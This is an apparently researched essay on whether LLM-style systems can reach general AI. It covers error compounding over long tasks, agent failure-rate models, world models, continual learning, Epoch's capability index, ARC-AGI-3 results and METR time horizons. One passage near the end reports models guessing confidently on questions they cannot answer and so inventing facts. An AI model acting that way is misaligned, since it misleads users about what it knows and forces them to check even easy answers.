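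Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested real models on a task with very easy steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the facts and the plan, so the model only had to keep carrying out the steps without making a mistake.

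All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of this group, the open model Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted longer, but their accuracy on each turn also fell as the run went on, so the errors were not independent. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to include mistakes at a chosen rate. The more mistakes they inserted, the worse the models did on turn 100. A model trained to continue text in a way that fits what came before will tend to follow errors with more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and they still found it in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

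The result changed with Qwen3 models that had been trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. These stayed accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, the large model DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432.

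LeCun's formula thus overestimated the reliability of plain LLMs, whose errors led to further errors, and underestimated that of LLMs trained to reason. Adding numbers is very different from running a project, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for real work. Still, the experiment offers some evidence of transfer, since training on other problems seems to have removed a general weakness.

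*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) examined how errors persist when a model keeps a count over a long, easy task while added text disrupts its work. Once a wrong count entered the model's history, it persisted. Stating the exact correct count before each message eliminated the errors, but a single correction did not reliably hold. The correct count came from outside the system, and a working agent would need a dependable way to obtain it.

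Agents are not especially good at finding their own errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which they were worse at detecting and recovering from their own mistakes than at recognising external ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 comparison of three models that tried to correct themselves without outside help. GPT-3.5, which answered 66% of questions correctly at first, repaired 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model, which started at 94%, repaired only 16.7%, perhaps because a strong model's remaining errors are deeper. It still finished with about 5% of its answers wrong, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5. Both repair rates are far below the 90% in the worked example, but these models lacked the outside help an agent has when it can run tests or look up a record.

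Software around the model can also do the correcting. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves. LLMs working alone had gone wrong within a few hundred. Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh call of the model, which saw only what it needed for that move, and sampled answers until one of them was k votes ahead. If there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

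pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99%, a three-vote lead would give about a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and a four-vote lead would give a 99% chance. The system did finish, using fairly small models with no special training in reasoning.

This shows that long tasks are mathematically possible with token-by-token prediction, but it does not make ordinary long tasks easy. In the puzzle, somebody had already divided the work into tiny steps, and voting works only where the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. When a model misunderstands what a client wants, ten samples may well contain the same misunderstanding.

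### Do agents have a half-life?

A related proposal treats the length of a task as human working time instead of a number of steps. METR had timed people on a set of software, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks and then run AI agents on them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that each agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute that a person would need. If T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

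S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. The length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose half-life was 59 minutes, the predicted length was 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error. By the same rule, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 51 seconds.

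Ord explained the pattern by supposing that a long task consists of many subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. This would mean that agents rarely recover from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. Twelve hours is eight times as long, or eight half-lives, so a constant rate would give them a 0.4% success rate (Ord's text gives 6.25%), but their actual rate was above 20%.

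Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the scale and κ describes how the risk of failure changes. The risk is constant when κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to withdraw the constant rate in February 2026. He also warned that Hamilton's curve puts the 99% task length at one-twentieth of what METR's own curve implies, while the two fit the data about equally well.

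The withdrawal may have been premature. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make risk appear to fall over the course of a task even if it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate on 10-minute tasks is about 72%. If all tasks had the same constant risk, that result would imply a success rate below 4% on 100-minute tasks. The actual average would be about 25%, because the agent still completes half of the easy tasks, though it fails almost all the hard ones.

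Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate these explanations. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, a model is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a 30-minute task as in one attempt at a 60-minute task of the same kind. If the two successes are more likely, the risk rises with task length. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's repeated runs and found no model for which the data clearly showed falling risk. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier release, the data suggested rising risk. The result was less stable in the newer release, where it depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

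This analysis depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, including that each minute of a long task is no harder for an agent than a minute of a short one. Ord's rule is a reasonable approximation near the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, but a poor basis for claims about 99% reliability. To settle this, researchers would have to run agents repeatedly on versions of the same task that differ in length.

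Zhao also cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that suggests random slips are less important. When METR ran an agent several times on the same task, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Many failures probably come from something the agent cannot do, so neither a second attempt nor a vote among several attempts would fix them.

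### Planning and models of the world

LeCun also argues, separately from his objection about compounding, that an agent needs a world model to plan, because it must compare actions before it takes them. Brown University (2026) reported from his visit that he defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. He thinks such models have to come from video, audio and other sensor data, because text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world.

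In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun predicted that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. About a year later, ChatGPT could answer that kind of question. Text evidently contains more information about the physical world than he had supposed.

LeCun's current claim is about raw signals such as video and industrial sensor data. At a conference in the summer of 2026, he said that "LLMs are completely useless, essentially" for these, as French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reported, and he pointed to the absence of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars. "Useless" is an overstatement, since Gato controlled a robot arm by predicting tokens. But V-JEPA 2, which learned from video, shows that his preferred approach has strengths in this area.

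In many settings an agent can also manage without predicting much. A coding agent that is unsure what a change will do can make the change, run the program and undo it. For some other questions, an agent can call an engineer's simulation as a tool, in effect borrowing a world model. Neither option helps much where mistakes are permanent and nobody has built a good simulation. LeCun's objection is strongest for this kind of work, and in a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences he mentions treating patients and controlling industrial processes.

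### Learning from experience

Sutton makes a more fundamental objection, that predicting text is not a sensible place to start. He explained why in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his view, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. An agent learns what achieves a goal by acting and seeing what happens, whereas an LLM learns what a person would say. He argues that because nothing in ordinary conversation tells the model whether its answer was right, it has no knowledge that further experience could correct.

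Silver and Sutton are milder about LLMs in their joint essay. They credit LLMs with "a sweeping level of generality" and admit that earlier reinforcement learning never got from simulations with clear scores to open-ended problems in the real world. Their main point is that human data will run out, because developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong model. Human data also, by definition, does not include new theorems or technologies. They conclude that future agents should learn over months or years from the results of their own actions.

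Patel replied that LLMs could be the starting point for this kind of learning. A model trained on human text gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can reward those. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge never "has to be bad", but said that in practice researchers become attached to it and methods that learn from experience overtake them. He made the same argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, with examples from several decades of AI.

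Learning from experience has become an important way to improve AI systems, as Silver and Sutton predicted, but AlphaProof and the reasoning models all began as language models, which first learn by imitating human text. Nobody has yet tested Sutton's stronger prediction, that a system which learns without first imitating people will overtake those built on language models.

Silver has now set out to test it. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) described him as having long argued that only reinforcement learning could take AI beyond human knowledge. His investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that his company plans a learner with "No pre-training. No imitation." If the learner became broadly competent, that would be direct evidence against the claim that only LLM-style systems are general. Its designers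 will have to solve the problem of the 20 correct choices without help from text.

### Learning on the job

Patel argues that LLMs have not replaced more office workers mainly because they do not improve with experience on the job. A new employee, by contrast, is often of little use in the first week but valuable after six months. In a June 2025 essay, he compared using an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one only written notes on what went wrong. He argued that no set of notes would be good enough to teach a student to play.

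The technical premise is correct for most systems in use. The model's parameters stay fixed after training, and new information about a user goes into its input or a memory file. Developers cannot simply keep training the model during use because, as Javed explains in the Sequoia podcast, updating a whole network on one new example damages its earlier training, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

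Some products do keep learning. Javed gives the example of the coding company Cursor, which collects data from many users of its Tab model and then updates the model on the whole batch. Updating in batches avoids much of the forgetting, but the model learns one customer's habits slowly because that customer's data is a tiny share of the batch.

Sutton and Javed propose a different remedy for catastrophic forgetting. Each parameter would have its own learning speed, so most would barely change when a new example arrived, and the network would regularly gain new units with random starting values so that it could keep learning. Sutton says this approach makes the problem "totally curable", but Javed says developers could not add it to an existing LLM and would have to train a new one from scratch. The method is still only a plan for large models, and the two expect to work on it over the next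 couple of years.

One reply, made in a reader's comment under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, is that the model itself may not need to learn, because continual learning can be a property of the whole system. An agent could use good notes to keep track of which supplier always sends its invoices late. Notes would help less with an editor's sense of when a paragraph drags, which people acquire through practice and can rarely write down. Longer inputs and better memory software will extend what an agent can learn this way, but nobody knows how far.

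Patel's objection is mostly about timing. In the June 2025 essay he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, for any white-collar work. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast he said he expected LLMs to reach general AI first and then build systems that follow Sutton's vision. His diagnosis still fits most products at the end of 2026, but it does not rule out an LLM-style solution.

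### Learning efficiently, and learning like a brain

In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. By this definition, a chess player who reaches a certain standard after a hundred games is more intelligent than one who needs a million, although they are equally skilled. The range of tasks a system can do is therefore not a sign of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

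The definition matters when the work changes, though an employer who just needs the accounts done might reasonably care only about skill. The definition is also open to argument about what counts as experience, because an LLM needs an enormous amount of text in training but can then learn some new tasks from a handful of examples. Supporters compare the training to human evolution, while critics reply that evolution, unlike training, did not provide the answers.

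Chollet expected that making language models larger would not solve his ARC puzzles, and for five years it did not. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, solved most of the first set, and Chollet accepted this as a real advance in adapting to new problems. His prediction was correct for text prediction alone but not for the wider class of LLM-style systems.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects general AI to come from a design other than LLMs. He argues that LLMs get their abilities from imitation, whereas humans developed language, science and a modern economy over many generations with nobody to copy. He attributes this to a learning method in the brain, guided by built-in drives, that researchers have not yet reproduced. He thinks a system using such a method might need much less computation than today's LLMs and could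 arrive with little warning.

The best evidence against Byrnes's view is work like AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, in which language models and search found results that no person had written down. Byrnes can answer that an automatic checker told those systems when they had succeeded, while the people who founded new sciences had to decide for themselves what counted as success. His view is hard to test at present because he expects LLMs to keep improving for some time before they fall short. It would be strong evidence against his view if an LLM-style system started a new field of research and developed it for months without human direction. If he is right, trends in LLM performance are a poor guide to when general AI will arrive.

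## Test results across many fields

A system that is becoming more general should improve on many kinds of test at once. LLM-style systems have done so, and by late 2026 the best had nearly full marks on several tests that researchers had designed to be hard for AI. But their results are still very uneven, and we can rarely tell from scores alone whether a skill came from transfer (practice on other tasks) or coverage (practice on tasks of the same kind).

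### One scale for many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Few benchmarks stay useful for long, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

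Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and the first ARC-AGI test have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model goes from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

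Epoch AI's software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the recorded scores. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they took. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It puts the GPT-4 of March 2023 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162 (90% interval 159 to 166). The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

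These numbers are good for ranking models and spotting changes in the rate of progress, but a one-point gain does not always mean the same increase in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The index also has no natural human level. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so a single score cannot correctly place both people and models.

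### Why scores rise together

The index works because benchmarks mostly agree about which models are better. Across 17 of them, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. (Epoch's notes reverse these two figures at one point, but they are close either way.)

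Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test, and Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates will show higher correlations for this reason. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found that the best single weighted sum of scores, with every weight positive, accounted for about half of the variance between models. Human test scores show a similar pattern. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation. The AI result is less secure because many models lacked scores on some tests. Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from similar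 models, which may make the data look more uniform than they are. Estimates of the number of factors vary. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found only one.

A shared factor could be a real general ability, so that improving it raises scores in every field. It could also result from developers investing in the same set of skills. If customers want models that can code, read charts and do mathematics, every large developer will buy training data for all three, and the scores will rise together even if no skill helps with any other. Epoch calls these the "deep" and "contingent" explanations and points out that benchmark scores would look much the same under both.

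The second-largest pattern in Epoch's data separates models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the reverse profile. The first group consists largely of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, which evidently did not make its models equally strong at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in later models, though the gap in mathematics may be closing. This evidence is limited, but both explanations are probably partly right: developers pay for progress in each field, and some of that progress carries over to other fields.

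### A score in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on a theory of human cognition instead of existing benchmarks. It divides cognition into ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means matching a well-educated adult.

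GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% (58% in the paper's first version). The scores in each area are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 earned all 10 points in mathematics, up from GPT-4's 4, and 7 points in on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 earned none. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, the weakness behind Patel's complaint that LLMs do not learn on the job.

Giving every ability the same weight keeps the calculation simple, but strength in one area can hide a complete failure in another. A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth would score 90%, even if it forgot every conversation. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored the same profiles with a method that penalises imbalance, and GPT-5 fell to about 24%. The right penalty depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. Written notes can partly replace memory, so 24%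 may be too low, but the original 57% is probably too high for judging performance on long projects. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still covers only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so these scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests come closer to measuring how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. The first two versions consist of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

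*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scoring rule that rewards learning from little experience. If a person completes a level in *h* actions and an AI system takes *a* actions, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a limit of 115%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Only actions count, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, however much computation it uses.

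ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, based its comparison on about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. The Decoder described the human standard as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead uses the median among players who completed the level, which is an easier standard to beat.

When the test came out, ARC Prize (2026) reported 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly that changed:

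| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
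| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The jump between July and September comes partly from a change in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, scored at most 62.7% in the standard harness, costing $26,098, and 99.9% with the adapter, costing $18,817. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize turned its reasoning setting off.

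OpenAI had already blamed much of GPT-5.6's confusion on a harness that discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that people were comparing GPT-5.6's 7.8% with a GPT-6 score from a different test condition. The objection is fair, but GPT-6's 62.7% is still a very large improvement in two months. The higher score is also more relevant to claims about LLM-style systems, because memory software is part of the system and a person who forgot all their reasoning after each move would play badly too.

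With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. In its notes, it reduced each game to a compact symbolic model of where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. LeCun thinks text-trained systems are badly suited to this kind of planning, but these games are far simpler than the physical world. People remain much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts.

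The table also shows the limits of ranking models on a single scale. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse than GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-2 but far better on ARC-AGI-3. One general ability cannot produce that reversal, though a difference in harness might, and ARC Prize's list does not state which harness each model used. Inkling 2 Small solves most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and almost nothing in ARC-AGI-3, but that could mean only that the newer test is harder.

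ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change but does not call the model general AI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which most work lacks.

### Strong and weak results side by side

The strongest results of 2026 are in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, appeared in November, and its authors had used AI. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected it to reach 2. The same day, OpenAI published solutions to what *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*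 (Huiberts, 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation.

AI has also caught up with strong human competitors in forecasting. AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had previously won this contest, which is open to both people and machines. In a separate comparison, ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

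Language models are less reliable at controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is impressive for a model that was not built to control robots, but few people would accept a household robot that failed so often. Performance also depends on how the model and robot are connected. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

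GPT-6.2 Astra also does badly at declining to answer when it does not know, which most people find easier than proving theorems. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026), Artificial Analysis reports that at maximum effort the model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. If a model got 50 of 100 questions right, a rate of 59% would mean it answered about 30 of the others wrongly and left about 20 unanswered, so the rate is not the share of its answers that were wrong.

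Guessing seems to have little to do with general ability. In Artificial Analysis's October figures, the guessing rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97% on ARC-AGI-3. The difference probably comes from how each company trains its models, and Argon's rate suggests that the problem can be fixed. Guessing still matters a great deal to users, because if a model solves hard problems but also invents facts, they have to check even its answers to easy ones.

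There is some order in the "jagged" pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Software can check a formal proof line by line, so a system can make many attempts and keep the one that works. A robot handling a glass can't rely on repeated attempts, because it may break the glass on the first one.

### What a test cannot show

Leaked questions are the simplest problem. If a question and its answer appeared in a model's training text, a correct answer may show only that the model memorised it. Keeping questions secret helps, but forecasting contests offer better protection because nobody knows the answers until after the forecasts are in.

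Even when a benchmark's questions are secret, developers can train a model on thousands of similar tasks, a weakness that Chollet pointed out in 2019. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index will overestimate models trained this way, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

The choice of tasks introduces a further bias. Most benchmarks need automatic marking, so their designers favour verifiable tasks, on which reinforcement learning also works best. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration since 2024 may therefore be weaker in work that is harder to verify. Human judges can help. Epoch AI notes that the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as students'. But experts are slow and expensive, and most fields lack marking standards refined over decades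 of competition. Benchmarks on which the best models fail also tend to attract attention, which creates a bias in the other direction.

Researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School found that benchmarks often test abilities their designers did not intend. A reasoning test, for example, may depend heavily on specialist knowledge. Answer keys can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for part of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch adjusts the scores to allow for it.

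### Separating transfer from coverage

There is some evidence that models can transfer skills to tasks similar to those they have practised. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports progress on puzzles from a game that Epoch has not disclosed and that developers are unlikely to have trained on. Models also write large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results are hard to explain if a model can do only what it has practised. However, the tasks still resemble practised ones, because they are puzzles and programs that a computer can check.

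Models seem weaker at learning over a longer period. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and Epoch found little evidence that they improved. The models predated GPT-6, so the result may be out of date.

Altered versions of a familiar task can reveal when a system is relying on memorised patterns. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes changing ARC tasks in controlled ways. One version might change the colours but keep the rule, while another might change the rule but keep the grid looking the same. A system that has worked out the rule should ignore the first change and respond to the second. This would show whether it had understood the puzzle, but not whether that understanding helps with a different kind of task, such as judging a business plan.

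To distinguish transfer from coverage, Epoch suggests an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for. The index could not predict models' scores on it, because its difficulty would be unknown, but it could predict their order. If models released at about the same time ranked much as they do on the index, that would be evidence for transfer, whereas an order that depended on which companies had bought training data in a neighbouring field would be evidence for coverage. Outsiders can run this test only imperfectly because they don't know what the models saw in training.

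A developer could learn more by training two copies of the same model and giving one a large amount of extra practice on verifiable tasks such as coding and mathematics. Neither copy would get extra practice in jobs such as negotiating a lease or planning a museum exhibition. Experts would then grade both copies' work on those jobs without knowing which copy had produced it. If the copy with extra practice did clearly and repeatedly better, that would be direct evidence that the practice transfers to work that no program can score. If it did better only at code and mathematics, developers would have to train models for each field separately.

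## Measuring how long a task AI can complete

METR, the research organisation whose timed tasks were the basis for the half-life debate, reports AI ability in the working time of a skilled person. This unit is more familiar than a benchmark score, since an employer cannot tell from a ten-point rise on a benchmark how much work a system can be left to do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the New York Times compared METR's chart of the results to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The chart is the most direct evidence that LLM-style systems can complete long tasks, though nearly all of its data come from software tasks.

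### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, all scored by software. Sixty-six are single steps that take a programmer 30 seconds or less, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Most of the others come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster without changing what it does.

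METR then timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, as they did the tasks, for 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. One very slow person raises this less than they would raise an ordinary average. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without a usable human time, a researcher estimated the length.

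Each AI system attempted every task about eight times. Where a task gave partial scores, an attempt counted as a success if it reached a threshold that represented human performance. METR then fitted a logistic curve to each system's results:

success rate at length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On a task twice as long as the horizon, a system with a slope of 1 succeeds one time in three, and a system with a slope of 2 succeeds one time in five. Rearranging the equation gives the length at which a system succeeds with any chosen probability p:

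p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. For 95%, it is 1/19.

### A worked example

In March 2026 the leading model on METR's list was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 50% horizon is thus roughly ten times the 80% one, so 4^(1/β) must be about 10, which makes β about 0.6. The 95% horizon is then

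12 hours × (1/19)^(1/0.6) ≈ 5 minutes

The estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 is 95% reliable on five-minute tasks comes from extending a fitted curve and is not a METR finding. Small changes in the inputs change it a great deal. If the 80% horizon had been 90 minutes, β would have been 2/3 and the 95% horizon about 9 minutes. Extended in the other direction, the curve gives the model a 33% chance of completing a 40-hour task, although the longest task in the collection takes 30 hours.

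The 50% and 80% horizons depend on each other because a single slope has to fit both easy and hard tasks. METR demonstrated the problem by changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success in Claude Opus 4.6's results. Although the altered results were strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Conversely, METR (2026) warns that getting better at tasks near the limit of a system's ability can lower its 80% horizon.

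METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and almost no errors in the tasks. If a faulty scoring program made 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect system would score only 98%.

In the original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With the constant failure rate that Ord proposed, they would have been about three times shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about ten times shorter, so the headline 50% figure was even further from the length of task a user could hand over with some confidence.

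### A trend that became steeper

According to Kwa and colleagues, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the larger suite, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161 days) and every 89 days since 2024. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days. The commonly quoted doubling times of "seven months" and "four months" therefore refer to different years as well as different sets of tasks.

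| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
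| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |

All rows except the last are METR's January estimates. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had made the slopes too shallow and so inflated the 50% horizons of recent models. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for that model.

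Part of the steeper trend comes from the change of tasks. The old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the years since 2023. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper even though the models are the same. METR considers the new suite an improvement but says it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

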